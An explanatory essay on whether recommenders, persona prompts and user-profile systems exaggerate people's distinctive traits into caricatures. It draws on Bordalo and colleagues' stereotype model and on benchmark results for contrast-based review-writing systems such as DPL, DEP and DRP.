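# Do AI models turn people into caricatures when they learn them by contrast with everyone else?

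## What does it mean to learn a person by contrast, and when is the result a caricature?

Learning by contrast means representing a person or group by what sets them apart from others. The person or group a system represents is the target, and the people it compares the target with, often everyone else, are the reference group. Film recommenders, chat assistants that keep notes on their users, and language models that stand in for survey respondents can all work this way. The method is efficient because most of what is true of one person is true of nearly everybody, so the differences are most useful for telling people apart. But a system that relies on differences may also exaggerate them, turning a real but modest difference into a stereotype.

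A film fan whose viewing history is 30% comedies, on a service where the average is 20%, likes comedy more than most people do, and a recommender should use that. But 70% of what the fan watches is something else. If the service stores only the line "likes comedy more than most", a program that reads it later can't distinguish this fan from someone who watches nothing but comedies. If the program takes the line to mean "wants comedy in everything", it will offer comedies every evening and play up the jokes when it describes a war film.

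*Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025) surveys a line of research that grew out of a 2018 paper by Steck. In Steck's example, a proportionate response to a user who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films is to recommend about 70% romance and 30% action. By the same rule, the comedy fan should get about three comedies in every ten suggestions. Recommenders miss this target in both directions. *Crank up the volume* (2019), a study of how recommendation algorithms treat film genres, found that some amplified the preferences in the data and others dampened them.

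Caricature is easier to see in language models because it appears in the text they write. *Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gave a model the sentence "I enjoy comedy movies" and asked it about *Blade Runner 2049*, a sombre science fiction film. The paper's method amplifies the effect of such a sentence by an adjustable amount. At moderate settings, the reply stated that the film is not a comedy. At the highest setting, it included a passage on "Replicant humor" and described one actor's delivery as campy comic relief. The paper deliberately paired mismatched genres and films, and it counted this reply as a success.

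An assistant can also produce a caricature without comparing people. In *OP-Bench* (2026), assistants with a memory retrieved stored facts about the user even when they were irrelevant to the question, and then gave them too much weight. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) treats the same fault as a central challenge for personalized agents, which can remember a fact correctly but use it too often or in the wrong setting. A system can therefore arrive at "wants comedy in everything" in at least two ways. It can overstate the strength of the preference, which is what contrast mainly affects, or it can judge the strength correctly but apply the preference where it doesn't belong.

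### Where the comparison enters

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It picks one, appends it, and repeats until the reply is complete. To fit the output to a particular person, a developer changes the text the model starts from. In another example from He and colleagues, putting "I am a toddler" before a request to explain Newton's second law makes simple words more probable and equations less probable.

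A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a described person or group member. For instance, in *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) had GPT-4 write online forum comments as a person of a stated age, gender, race or political leaning. A user history serves a similar purpose but gives the model evidence about the person instead of a label. The developer stores what someone has written or chosen and pastes the relevant parts, or a summary, into the prompt.

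Neither technique needs an explicit reference group. A developer can add one at any of three stages.

- Choosing which traits to record. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Makes You Unique*, built a system that writes product reviews in a given user's manner. It takes a review the user wrote, finds a few representative reviews of the same product by other people, and has a language model list how the user's differs in writing style, emotional tone and content. A summary of those differences goes into the prompt.
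- Learning a representation. Qiu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization*, turn each review into an embedding, a long list of numbers that encodes its meaning and style. They subtract other reviewers' embeddings from the user's and average the results.
- Generating text. He and colleagues run the model twice at every word, once with the user's sentence and once without it, and push the probabilities further in the direction in which the sentence moved them. A number called the contrast weight, written λ, sets how far. At λ = 0 the model writes its ordinary reply to the prompt.

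He and colleagues use the model's own reply to a user about whom it has no information as the reference, instead of a group of people. That reply may not match the average person. Cheng and colleagues, who also use an unmarked "person" for comparison, warn that English speakers often conflate "person" with "man".

A description learned by contrast depends on the reference group. If the film fan is compared with members of a comedy club, who watch 50% comedies, the same history is described as "likes comedy less than most". Both descriptions are accurate, but they compare the fan with different groups, and a program that receives one of them without its reference group can't interpret it.

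Contrast doesn't exaggerate a difference by itself: subtracting a baseline of 20% from 30% gives the actual difference, 10 percentage points. Problems arise when a later step multiplies that figure, or when the system discards the baseline and keeps only the direction of the difference. Both review-writing systems partly guard against losing the baseline by supplying the user's own past reviews alongside the differences.

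### What makes a portrayal a caricature

The clearest case of contrast with a multiplier comes from drawing. Brennan (1982), in *Caricature generator*, wrote a program that compares a face with a norm, meaning an average face, and then distorts it further away from that norm. The aim was a picture "more like the face than the face itself". Rhodes, Brennan and Carey (1987), in *Identification and Ratings of Caricatures*, used the program in an experiment. It stored each face as 169 points joined into 37 lines, measured how far each point lay from the matching point on the average face, and enlarged every one of those distances by the same proportion. In symbols,

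drawing = face + k × (face − norm),

where k = 0 gives the accurate drawing and k = 0.5 exaggerates every difference by half. A nose of average length hardly changes; a long one grows. Negative values of k pull the face towards the average and give an "anticaricature".

The same arithmetic works on the film fan. With k = 0.5 the portrayal has 35% comedies, with k = 1 it has 40%, and with k = 3 it has 60%. (The contrast weight λ plays the part of k, except that it acts on the logarithms of word probabilities.)

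Rhodes and colleagues showed the drawings to twenty graduate students who knew the people depicted. The students named the caricatures faster than the accurate drawings, and the accurate drawings faster than the anticaricatures, though they were right equally often with all three. This was a small experiment on faces, and it may not carry over to tastes or opinions. But it shows that a portrayal can become easier to recognise as it becomes less accurate. A similar effect may explain why the fifteen raters in He and colleagues' study judged replies more personalized as the contrast weight rose. Those raters scored how well each reply fitted the stated taste, not whether the fan would have wanted it.

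Cheng and colleagues applied the idea to language models and gave the definition used in the rest of this discussion. A caricature individuates, meaning that it stays faithful to the properties that distinguish the subject from others, and it exaggerates those properties, which makes the subject easier to identify. A model that gives the film fan 20% comedies has described the average viewer, so it fails to individuate. At 30% it individuates without exaggerating, and at 60% it does both and produces a caricature. If the model gives the fan a passion for westerns, which the fan never watches, nobody could use the portrayal to pick the fan out. Cheng and colleagues do not count such a complete distortion as a caricature.

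Their own example concerns a group, nonbinary people. When GPT-4 was asked to write a forum comment on computers and electronics, it stayed on topic if the commenter was "a person" but wrote mostly about identity if the commenter was a nonbinary person. Some nonbinary people do write about identity, perhaps more than others do. The portrayal therefore keeps something distinctive, but it goes wrong because that one feature crowds out the topic.

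### Three errors that look alike

People who complain that a model stereotypes a group may mean any of three faults. The first is an inflated gap, where the model places two groups further apart than they really are. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) measures this by taking the share of each group that gives a high answer and subtracting the lowest share from the highest. It does this for both the model and real people, then divides the model's gap by the real one. The result is called the gap inflation, and a value of 1 means the model's gap is the right size.

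Reduced within-group spread is a separate fault: the model can get each group's average right and still make its members too much alike. Over-determination means that group membership predicts a person's answers better in the model than it does among real people. Chen and colleagues measure this with η² (eta squared), the share of all variation in answers that group membership explains. It runs from 0, when group membership explains none of the variation, to 1, when it explains all of it.

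Suppose two groups of equal size rate a policy from 0 to 100. Their real averages are 45 and 55, and the standard deviation within each group, roughly how far a typical member is from the group's average, is 15.

| | Group averages | Standard deviation within groups | Gap inflation | Variation explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 45 and 55 | 15 | 1 | 10% |
| Model with inflated gap | 35 and 65 | 15 | 3 | 50% |
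| Model with reduced spread | 45 and 55 | 5 | 1 | 50% |
| Model with gap and spread both doubled | 40 and 60 | 30 | 2 | 10% |

The last column, η², is the variance between groups divided by the total variance. For real people, each group's average lies 5 points from the middle, so the variance between groups is 5² = 25, the variance within them is 15² = 225, and η² is 25/250, or 10%. Either tripling the gap or cutting the spread to a third raises η² to 50%. A high η² therefore shows over-determination but not which of the two faults produced it. A gap can also be exaggerated without over-determination, as in the bottom row, where it is twice the real size.

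If the ratings follow a bell curve, then among real people a randomly chosen member of the higher group outscores a randomly chosen member of the lower group about 68% of the time. In either of the models with a 50% share, that happens about 92% of the time. Because of this over-determination, someone who relied on such a model would be far too confident about a stranger's opinion after learning the stranger's group.

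Real cases can be far more extreme. Chen and colleagues found that political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. They call the simulated population a caricature.

*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports equally stark uniformity within demographic groups. The team gave GPT-5.4 twenty personas for each group, each with its own name, background and personality, and had each persona choose between two everyday actions. In 48.6% of 506 scenarios, all twenty personas in at least one group made the same choice. This figure needs careful reading because the team had searched for scenarios in which groups differed and kept only those. With only two options, it is also hard to separate variation within a group from differences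 between groups, since a group's average moves to one end when its members all agree.

The distinction between the faults also applies to digital twins, which are language models given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) lists insufficient individuation and stereotyping as separate distortions.

### Why exaggeration needs a measured fact

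Psychologists often use "stereotype" for any generalization about a social category. By that definition, even the true statement that the two groups above average 45 and 55 is a stereotype. Here the word has a narrower meaning, a generalization that exaggerates the real difference. Chen and colleagues estimate that political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles. A model that reproduced the 10% would be accurate, and one that showed no difference would understate the effect of political views.

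Acting on a difference between groups can be unfair even when the difference is accurate. An assistant that books a worse flight for a customer because of a true average about the customer's ethnic group has still done something objectionable. Alexander and colleagues recommend asking separately whether a demographic attribute is a legitimate basis for the decision at hand, which is a question about fairness that measurements of gap or spread can't answer.

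Whether a portrayal exaggerates is an empirical question, and intuition is a poor guide to it. Alexander and colleagues showed 500 people cases in which simulated groups behaved differently and asked which cases most deserved a review for bias. In one, female personas were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another found it plausible. A third participant rejected a different case, in which men called caregivers more often than women did, because women are supposedly more attentive to children. Participants were partly checking the model against their own stereotypes, so they could mistake a familiar exaggeration for realism.

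Cheng and colleagues' measure of caricature has a different limit because it compares a simulation with other text from the same model. It can detect when a simulation reflects the persona much more than the topic, but it can't show how far real members of the group differ from everyone else. Measuring that difference requires asking real people and the model the same question and computing the same statistic on both sets of answers, as Chen and colleagues did with two large surveys.

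For the film fan, the measured fact is the viewing log, which is an imperfect measure of taste. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach point out that old preferences may no longer hold. The log may also be short. If the 30% stands for three comedies among ten films, a viewer with only the average 20% chance of picking a comedy each time would still watch three or more about a third of the time, by luck.

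## Why would attention to differences exaggerate them?

A longer viewing log would reduce the risk of error from luck, but someone who read it could still exaggerate the fan's taste. In *Stereotypes*, the economists Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016) argue that people exaggerate because, when they think about a group, its most distinctive members come to mind first and so receive too much weight.

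Bordalo and colleagues give a mathematical form to what psychologists call the kernel-of-truth hypothesis, which holds that a stereotype starts from a real difference and may exaggerate it. This differs from two older accounts. Economists have usually treated stereotyping as the rational use of correct group averages, which leaves no room for systematic error. A sociological tradition treats stereotypes as false and derogatory products of prejudice, which doesn't fit flattering or roughly accurate ones such as "the Dutch are tall".

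### From a ratio to a distorted belief

The model sorts the members of a group into types, such as age brackets or hair colours. Call the target group G and the reference group "not G". Then p(t|G) is the share of the target that belongs to type t, and p(t|not G) is the share of the reference group that does. The likelihood ratio of the type is

p(t|G) / p(t|not G).

A ratio of 2 means that the type is twice as common in the target as in the reference group. The model builds on work by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who called a type with a high ratio "representative" of the group, though "distinctive" is the closer everyday word. A rare trait can have a high ratio even when the groups barely differ. If 3% of one group and 1% of the other have a trait, the ratio is 3. If 52% and 50% have it, the difference is still two percentage points, but the ratio is only 1.04.

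In the model, people have the true shares stored in memory but recall a distorted version of them:

believed share of t ∝ p(t|G) × [p(t|G) / p(t|not G)]^θ.

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each type's right-hand side by the total across all types makes the shares add up to 100%. The exponent θ (theta) is zero or more and sets the strength of the distortion. At θ = 0 the belief is accurate, and as θ grows, the most distinctive types take up a larger share of it.

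For the film fan, comedy has a ratio of 30/20 = 1.5 and everything else has a ratio of 70/80 = 0.875. With θ = 1, comedy gets a weight of 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 and everything else gets 0.7 × 0.875 = 0.61, so comedy's believed share is 42%. With θ = 2 it is 56%, and an observer would think that the fan watches mostly comedies. (The same formula describes some methods of steering a language model's text.)

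The power formula is one version of the model. In another, called truncation, people remember only the few most distinctive types. The main results hold for any rule that gives a type more weight as its own ratio rises and less as the ratios of other types rise.

Bordalo and colleagues suggest that memory exaggerates differences because people replace a hard question with an easier one. Someone who wonders how hair colour is distributed among the Irish instead answers which hair colour sets the Irish apart. This differs from confusing the chance that an Irish person has red hair with the chance that a red-haired person is Irish. The Irish are a tiny part of the world's population, so the second chance is very small, and anyone who confused the two would think red hair rarer among the Irish than it is. Attending to differences may also be useful. Vision works by contrast too, and people who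 attend to differences may notice quickly when a group changes, although the paper doesn't prove that this benefit outweighs the loss of accuracy.

### Why the most distinctive type is often an uncommon one

The paper's opening example is the belief that people in Florida are old. The first three columns of figures below come from the 2010 census data that Bordalo and colleagues use. The last two come from the power formula with illustrative values of θ, which nobody has estimated for this case.

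| Age | Florida | United States | Likelihood ratio | Believed share, θ = 1 | Believed share, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 24.0% | 26.9% | 0.89 | 21.0% | 18.0% |
| 20–44 | 31.7% | 33.6% | 0.94 | 29.3% | 26.6% |
| 45–64 | 27.0% | 26.4% | 1.02 | 27.1% | 26.6% |
| 65 and over | 17.4% | 13.1% | 1.33 | 22.6% | 28.9% |

Florida's age distribution is much like that of the country as a whole. The 65-and-over bracket is the smallest of the four, with about 17% of Floridians, but it is the one in which Florida differs most from the country. At θ = 2, it becomes the largest bracket in the believed population.

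Proposition 1 generalizes the example. Suppose two groups are similar enough that the types have the same order of frequency in both, so they share a most common type. The likelihood ratio for one group is the inverse of the other's, so the type most distinctive of one group is the least distinctive of the other. The shared type can't be the most distinctive in both, so at least one group's stereotype is built around a less common type. If the orders are opposite, the most common type in each group is also its most distinctive, and the stereotype is fairly reliable. The paper's example is blond hair among Swedes, compared with other Europeans.

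A single comparison can also produce one accurate stereotype and one inaccurate one. In a 2012 Gallup poll that Bordalo and colleagues discuss in their appendix, 58% of Republicans and 41% of Democrats said that God created humans in their present form, while only 5% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats said that humans evolved without God. Someone who guesses that a Republican is a creationist will be right more often than not. Evolution without God is the most distinctive Democratic belief because it is nearly four times as common among Democrats as among Republicans. But someone who guesses that a Democrat holds it will be wrong about four times in five.

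### Averages move apart, and so can spreads

Proposition 2 applies to traits with a natural order, such as income or test scores, when the likelihood ratio rises steadily along the scale. The top of the scale is then distinctive of the higher group and the bottom of the lower group. People overweight both ends, so they get the direction of the difference right but overestimate its size. On the mathematics section of the 2013 SAT, an American university entrance test, men averaged 531 points out of 800 and women 499, but men were twice as likely to get a perfect score. Someone who thinks first of the top scorers will overestimate the gap between the averages.

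Proposition 3 covers groups that have the same average but differ in how varied they are. Very high and very low values are distinctive of the more varied group, so people overestimate its variety and underestimate the other group's, while still getting both averages right. For example, if two groups follow bell curves with standard deviations of 10 and 12, the power formula with θ = 1 turns these into about 9 and 16. In this model, attention to differences can make a group's members seem more varied than they are, if variety is what sets the group apart, whereas psychologists often describe stereotypes as making members look alike.

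For averages, Bordalo and colleagues also derive a simple linear form, as an approximation for groups that are nearly the same:

believed mean of G = (1 + γ) × mean of G − γ × mean of not G.

The positive constant γ (gamma) measures how strong the exaggeration is. The right-hand side equals the mean of G plus γ times the difference between the two means. Brennan's caricature program uses the same formula, with the average face in place of the reference group's mean.

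To find the effect on the gap, let a and b be the true means of the two groups, and let people judge each group by contrast with the other. The believed gap is

[(1 + γ)a − γb] − [(1 + γ)b − γa] = (1 + 2γ)(a − b).

The gap is therefore inflated by a factor of 1 + 2γ. The term is 2γ because people exaggerate both groups, in opposite directions. If they exaggerate only the target and see the reference group accurately, as with the film fan and the average viewer, the factor is 1 + γ.

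When both groups follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, the power formula gives this linear form exactly, with γ = θ, and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. With γ = 1, two groups whose average ratings of a policy are 45 and 55 move to 35 and 65, as in the earlier table's model with an inflated gap. Contrast alone can therefore cause over-determination without making the members of either group more alike. Under the truncation rule, it also makes them more alike, because people forget the less distinctive half of each curve.

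### A different reference group gives a different stereotype

Only about 10% of Irish people have red hair, but the trait is rarer in most of Europe. Bordalo and colleagues consider a simplified case with two traits, hair colour and religion. They assume that Catholics are as common among other Europeans as among the Irish, so religion cancels out of the likelihood ratio and only red hair is distinctive. They then compare the Irish with the Scots, who have a similar share of redheads but fewer Catholics. Now hair colour cancels out, and the stereotypical Irish person becomes a Catholic, even though the Irish themselves haven't changed.

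The observer's estimate of the film fan's taste changes in the same way. With the average viewer as the comparison, the formula with θ = 1 raised the estimated comedy share from 30% to 42%. It lowers the estimate to 16% if the comparison is with members of the comedy club, who watch 50% comedies. An observer could overestimate or underestimate the fan's comedy share from the same log, depending on the comparison group.

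Bordalo and colleagues tested this dependence in an experiment with 301 participants. Each participant looked for 15 seconds at a picture of 25 cartoon girls beside 25 cartoon boys. Thirteen of the girls wore purple T-shirts and twelve wore green ones. Some participants saw boys in the same colours and numbers. Others saw boys in blue shirts instead of green, which made green distinctive of the girls and blue distinctive of the boys. Participants then said which colour was most common in each group, and could earn money for accurate answers.

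When the two groups matched, 35% of participants wrongly chose the colour with twelve shirts, compared with 46% when that colour was distinctive. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 1% of the time. Participants' estimates of the numbers also changed. There was actually one more purple shirt than shirts of the other colour, but on average participants reported 0.54 more when the groups matched and 0.72 fewer when they did not.

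These results support the direction of the effect the model predicts, but not its exact power formula. No boy in the second picture wore green, so the likelihood ratio of green was infinite, and the formula predicts that people would believe every girl wore green. Instead, the difference they reported between the colours shifted by little more than one shirt.

The T-shirt test was also the last of several designs, which the team revised as it went. When the team pooled all its experiments with unordered types (741 participants), people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to mistake the less common type for the most common one when that type was distinctive. The difference was in the predicted direction in five of the six samples. In the sixth, a laboratory test at Stanford with coloured shapes, people made the error slightly less often when the type was distinctive.

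Experiments with ordered types are closer to the claim about averages, but their results were weaker. Across 402 participants, people were again 9.3 points more likely to judge that a group had the higher average when its high values were distinctive, but chance would produce such a result about 6% of the time (p = .062), and only three of the five samples showed an effect in the predicted direction. In one online test, the share of people who thought that chocolate ice cream cones had more scoops than strawberry ones rose from 34% to 67% when only the chocolate group included five-scoop cones. With the same pictures in a laboratory at Ohio State University, the share fell from 45% to 36%. The team suspected that laboratory participants were wary of a trick. The likelihood ratio in these designs did not rise steadily along the scale, so the model's prediction depended on which weighting rule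 was used, and the mixed results do not clearly test Proposition 2.

### Later tests of the mechanism

The original team and the economist Frederik Schwerter later ran a simpler experiment, reported in *Memory and Representativeness* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2021). They showed 790 participants in Cologne and Milan a series of 50 images, made up of 15 blue numbers, 10 orange numbers and 25 other images, which were grey shapes for some participants and blue words for others. When asked which colour a randomly drawn number was more likely to be, 31.1% of those who had seen grey shapes chose orange, compared with 52.2% of those who had seen blue words. The blue-word group also recalled fewer blue numbers.

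The paper attributes the exaggeration to interference, in which the blue words make it harder for people to remember the blue numbers. Its formula includes a constant that keeps the weight finite when a type is absent from the reference group, which removes the problem with the green shirts. Bhatia (2017) offers a rival account, in which news and conversation spread stereotypes by repeating the distinctive cases. Repetition may well strengthen beliefs about the Irish, but it can't explain the errors in the experiment, where participants had just seen the coloured numbers for the first time.

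*Seeing What Is Representative* (Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel, 2023) found that contrast can distort how people see an individual as well as how they remember a group. Participants estimated a fictitious person's score, which was shown as a number of dots for a quarter of a second. The person belonged either to a green group with an average score of 40 or to an orange group with an average of 60. Participants who learned the person's group before seeing the dots estimated green members' scores about 1.7 points too low and orange members' scores about 1.8 points too high. These errors remained after accounting for any sensible use of the group average when the dots were hard to read.

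The experiment had 241 participants in four conditions. Both errors disappeared among participants who dealt with only one group throughout. They also largely disappeared, with practice, when participants saw the dots before they learned the group. Faulty memory of the groups is an unlikely cause, because the true distributions stayed on the screen. The errors were small next to the 20-point difference between the groups, but they persisted through dozens of rounds with feedback.

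### Beliefs about real groups

Abstract groups are easier to control in experiments, but people have little reason to care about them, so Bordalo and colleagues also studied a real social division using two sets of American political survey data. In the first, 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives answered questions about 45 moral issues, either for themselves or as they thought a typical liberal or conservative would. The second, the American National Election Survey, covers ten policy issues over several decades and provided 66 combinations of issue and year.

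People overstated the gap between liberals and conservatives in 109 of the 111 observations, by an average of 0.62 points on scales of six or seven points. The size of the error varied with the likelihood ratio, as the model predicts. For example, when asked how much it matters morally whether someone cared for a weak or vulnerable person, conservatives averaged 4.21, but people estimated the typical conservative's answer at 3.15. The answers most distinctive of conservatives on this question were low, far from their most common answer. The error was only 0.09 points on whether it can ever be right to kill a human being, where the most distinctive conservative answer was also the most common.

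The linear formula fit the data less well in detail. Beliefs about one group fell as the other group's true average rose, as contrast should produce, and the effect was statistically significant in five of six analyses. But the formula also implies that the two coefficients, 1 + γ and −γ, add up to 1. In the combined data, they were 0.96 and −0.58 for beliefs about conservatives, a sum of 0.38, and 0.73 and −0.25 for beliefs about liberals, a sum of 0.48. The evidence supports the signs of the coefficients, and researchers have since tested the equation on language models, but 1 + 2γ isn't an established constant of human judgment.

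The political data have two further limits. In the election survey, respondents estimated where the Democratic and Republican parties stood, but the true averages came from individuals who called themselves liberal or conservative, so some of the apparent error may be a real difference between the parties and those individuals. Also, researchers could not vary the reference group the way the experimenters did with the T-shirts.

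Gender is another real case. *Beliefs about Gender* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2019) found, in laboratory experiments on different fields of knowledge, that stereotypes contribute to the gap between men's and women's confidence in their own ability. The experiments had to separate this effect from a general tendency to overestimate performance on hard tasks.

### Are stereotypes mostly accurate?

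Some psychologists think research on stereotypes has emphasized error far too much. Jussim et al. (2018), in *Unasked Questions*, concede that not all stereotypes are accurate but call stereotype accuracy one of the largest and most replicable effects in social psychology. *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, a blog post on the Society for Personality and Social Psychology's site, counts more than 50 studies that assess it.

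Bordalo and colleagues partly accept this. As they read the literature, many studies of race and gender find that people's beliefs are roughly accurate, while others find that people overestimate or underestimate the differences. The evidence for exaggeration is stronger for age and politics. They quote the psychologist David Schneider's summary: "some stereotypes held by some people for some groups are sometimes accurate".

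Part of the disagreement comes from how accuracy is measured. Suppose that two groups differ by 2, 5 and 10 points on three traits, and that people believe the differences are 4, 10 and 20. The correlation between belief and truth is perfect, even though people believe every gap is twice its real size. Inflating every gap by the same factor doesn't lower the correlation, so a high correlation is no evidence against the kernel-of-truth model. Comparing the sizes of the believed and real gaps is a better test. PsyPost's *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude* describes a review by Alice Eagly and Judith Hall that used both methods on 57 studies of gender stereotypes. Whether the stereotypes were judged accurate depended on the criterion.

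The model has a real problem where direct comparison finds that people judge a gap accurately or understate it. If the likelihood ratio rises steadily along the scale, any θ above zero must widen the perceived gap between the averages. Some other influence may cancel the effect, since Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge that people also recall what is common and what they have heard about often. But in that case exaggeration is a tendency whose size researchers have to measure for each group and trait, and no single correction will work for all of them.

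Recent work on gender supports the idea that stereotypes contain some truth. Northwestern University's *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* (2026) reports that people held a stronger stereotype of women as caring in countries where women were more concentrated in occupations such as teaching. This doesn't settle how much people exaggerate, because a stereotype can reflect real differences between countries and still be too strong in all of them.

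In a reply to Jussim, the psychologists Bian and Cimpian object to how accuracy studies define a stereotype. Most of these studies ask people for numerical estimates, such as the percentage of a group that has some trait. Bian and Cimpian argue that in everyday reasoning people rely more on generic beliefs such as "women are caring", which are only loosely connected to any percentage. Someone could estimate the percentage well and still judge a stranger by the generic belief. The line "likes comedy more than most" in a stored user profile is generic in the same sense, so any exaggeration shows up only when a program uses the line to choose films or write a reply.

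## How do systems learn what distinguishes a user, and how much of it is chance?

Some recent systems compare the user with other people, then have a language model write lines such as "likes comedy more than most". Difference-aware Personalization Learning (DPL), the earlier of the two review-writing systems by Qiu and colleagues, is the easiest to follow because it does all of this in words. It tries to write the review that a particular Amazon customer would write of a film, album or book, given the product's title and description and the star rating and headline from the customer's review.

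### How DPL turns comparisons into a profile

DPL leaves the language model itself unchanged. It builds a profile of the customer and puts it into the prompt:

1. A keyword search retrieves the eight past reviews by the customer that best match the new product's description and the review headline.
2. For each of those eight products, DPL converts the available reviews into embeddings and sorts the reviewers into five clusters. It ignores the customer's own cluster and picks the most central reviewer from each of the other four.
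3. The language model reads the customer's review beside those four and describes how it differs in writing style (word choice and sentence structure), emotional style (positive, negative or neutral) and semantic style (how dense and coherent the information is).
4. The model condenses the eight descriptions, together with the customer's eight reviews, into a short profile.
5. The model writes the new review from the profile, the eight past reviews and the product details.

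Step 2 affects which traits look distinctive. Suppose the customer and 60% of a film's reviewers write short, blunt reviews. If they all fall into one cluster, the four comparison reviewers will come from the other 40%, and the model may well describe the customer as unusually brief. Cluster size isn't taken into account, so three eccentric reviewers can affect the comparison as much as three hundred ordinary ones.

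### DEP and DRP

Qiu and colleagues then compared reviews numerically, because a verbal comparison can miss differences and fills the prompt with other people's reviews. Their second system, Difference-aware Embedding-based Personalization (DEP), takes the embeddings of up to eight of the customer's most recent reviews and subtracts from each the average embedding of other people's reviews of the same product.

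Each embedding has 1,024 numbers, many of them irrelevant to the task. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder compresses them to 512 and learns to rebuild the original embedding from those. A penalty during training pushes most of the 512 numbers towards zero, so that only the most useful features remain.

Another small network converts the result into a soft prompt, a string of numbers that the language model takes as input in place of a word. For each past review, the model gets the text and two soft prompts, one for the review itself and one for the difference. Qiu and colleagues trained the small networks on 3,996 reviews and left the language model unchanged.

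A list of numbers can record the size of a difference as well as its direction, which gives DEP an advantage over a phrase. But the paper doesn't test whether the size survives compression or whether the language model uses it correctly. It warns that modelling differences between users may "amplify existing biases".

*Unveiling Inference Scaling for Difference-Aware User Modeling in LLM Personalization* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) introduced Difference-aware Reasoning Personalization (DRP), which describes differences in words, as DPL does, but without DPL's three fixed headings. It uses a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The model compares the customer's history with those of representatives from other clusters, chooses its own dimensions of difference, and defines and describes each one. A model (by default the same one) then removes differences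 it judges invalid or spurious. The remaining steps follow DPL.

### How much the comparison adds

All three systems use Amazon reviews that the DPL team prepared. The test sets contain 1,925 reviews of films and television, 1,754 of albums and 317 of books. DRP uses only the albums and books. Each system writes a review, and software compares it with the one the customer wrote. The simplest score, ROUGE-1, measures how many words the two share, while BLEU also counts shared phrases.

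The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for books. In the "own reviews" column, the model gets some of the customer's past reviews but no comparison with other people. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the models and settings differ between rows.

| Test | No information about the customer | Own reviews | DPL | Newer system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPL paper | 0.271 | 0.324 | 0.332 | |
| DEP paper, smaller model | 0.291 | 0.315 | 0.319 | 0.375 (DEP) |
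| DRP paper | 0.271 | 0.324 | 0.329 | 0.342 (DRP) |

Most of DPL's improvement over an impersonal review comes from showing the model the customer's own writing. DPL also beat stronger methods, which added a summary of the customer's reviews or material from one other customer. It scored higher than the best of them by 0.005 on books, 0.007 on films and 0.009 on albums. When Qiu and colleagues repeated the books test with a model of 32 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) instead of 14 billion, DPL scored 0.3338 and the method using the customer's own reviews alone scored 0.3337. A larger model may infer from the reviews most of what the comparison supplies.

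DEP's lead is much bigger, but unlike DPL, it was trained on Amazon reviews. Qiu and colleagues also tested DEP without the difference embeddings. It scored 0.372 on books and 0.305 on albums, compared with 0.375 and 0.317 for the full system. The difference embeddings help, but training accounts for most of the advantage on books.

Chen, Bai and colleagues report that DRP improves BLEU by up to 23% over DPL. In that comparison, DRP used a 32-billion-parameter model to find differences, while DPL used a 14-billion-parameter one. When DRP used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the gain on books was about 11%. With the smallest models, at 1.5 billion parameters, DRP scored below DPL.

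The choice of comparison reviewers made little difference to DPL's score on books. The score fell from 0.332 to 0.330 when Qiu and colleagues picked the reviewers at random, and by the same amount when they picked those least like the customer. Both changes are smaller than the variation they saw when they adjusted how randomly the model chooses its words. Yet a different reference group can change which of the customer's traits look distinctive, so much of what the profile contains probably has little effect on the score.

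Building contrast into training can also do harm. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on to the model for each user, with the user's texts as examples to imitate and other people's texts as examples to avoid. Two standard methods for this kind of training scored 0.298 and 0.315 in ROUGE-1 on review writing, below the 0.319 from training on the user's texts alone. This is probably because other people's texts have much in common with the user's, including ordinary competence at writing a review, and the training penalized all of it.

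Their correction estimates how much the user overlaps with other people, as a number α between 0 and 1, and replaces the penalty with

penalty on other people's texts − α × the same penalty applied to the user's own texts.

The subtraction removes an estimate of what users share, and a further adjustment scales up what remains. With the correction, the score rose to 0.353. Users who resembled their comparison group needed a larger α.

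### What the tests reward

None of the DPL, DEP or DRP evaluations measures exaggeration. They score how similar a generated review is to a real one, which gives some protection because a wild caricature will usually contain words the customer didn't use. But a low score could mean that the review overstates the customer's habits, understates them, or is about the wrong things.

The test also hides one of the most likely exaggerations. If a profile says that a customer is more critical than others, a system might portray that customer as disliking everything. It has little chance to do so in this test, because the prompt already contains the star rating and the headline. An assistant predicting whether the customer will like a film would not have that information.

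A generated review can share words with the real one and still get the customer's opinion wrong. In one of Qiu and colleagues' examples, a review of the second *Avengers* film, DEP correctly reproduced the customer's complaint that the film repeats the first one with a new villain. The paper describes the generated review as close to the real one in content and sentiment. But the generated review calls the second film "much better", while the customer wrote "I preferred one", meaning the first.

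DPL also uses a language model to rate, from 0 to 10, how well the generated review matches the real one. This can catch errors of meaning that word counts miss, but it still combines every kind of mismatch in a single number. Chen, Bai and colleagues also count how many unique and valid differences a system finds. A valid difference must be comparative, clear, limited to one property, assignable to one of five categories, and consistent in direction across several sources. Among the models they tried, those that found more such differences also had higher BLEU scores. Requiring consistency may remove some differences that arise by chance, but the definition sets no minimum size, so a system can raise its count by reporting more small differences.

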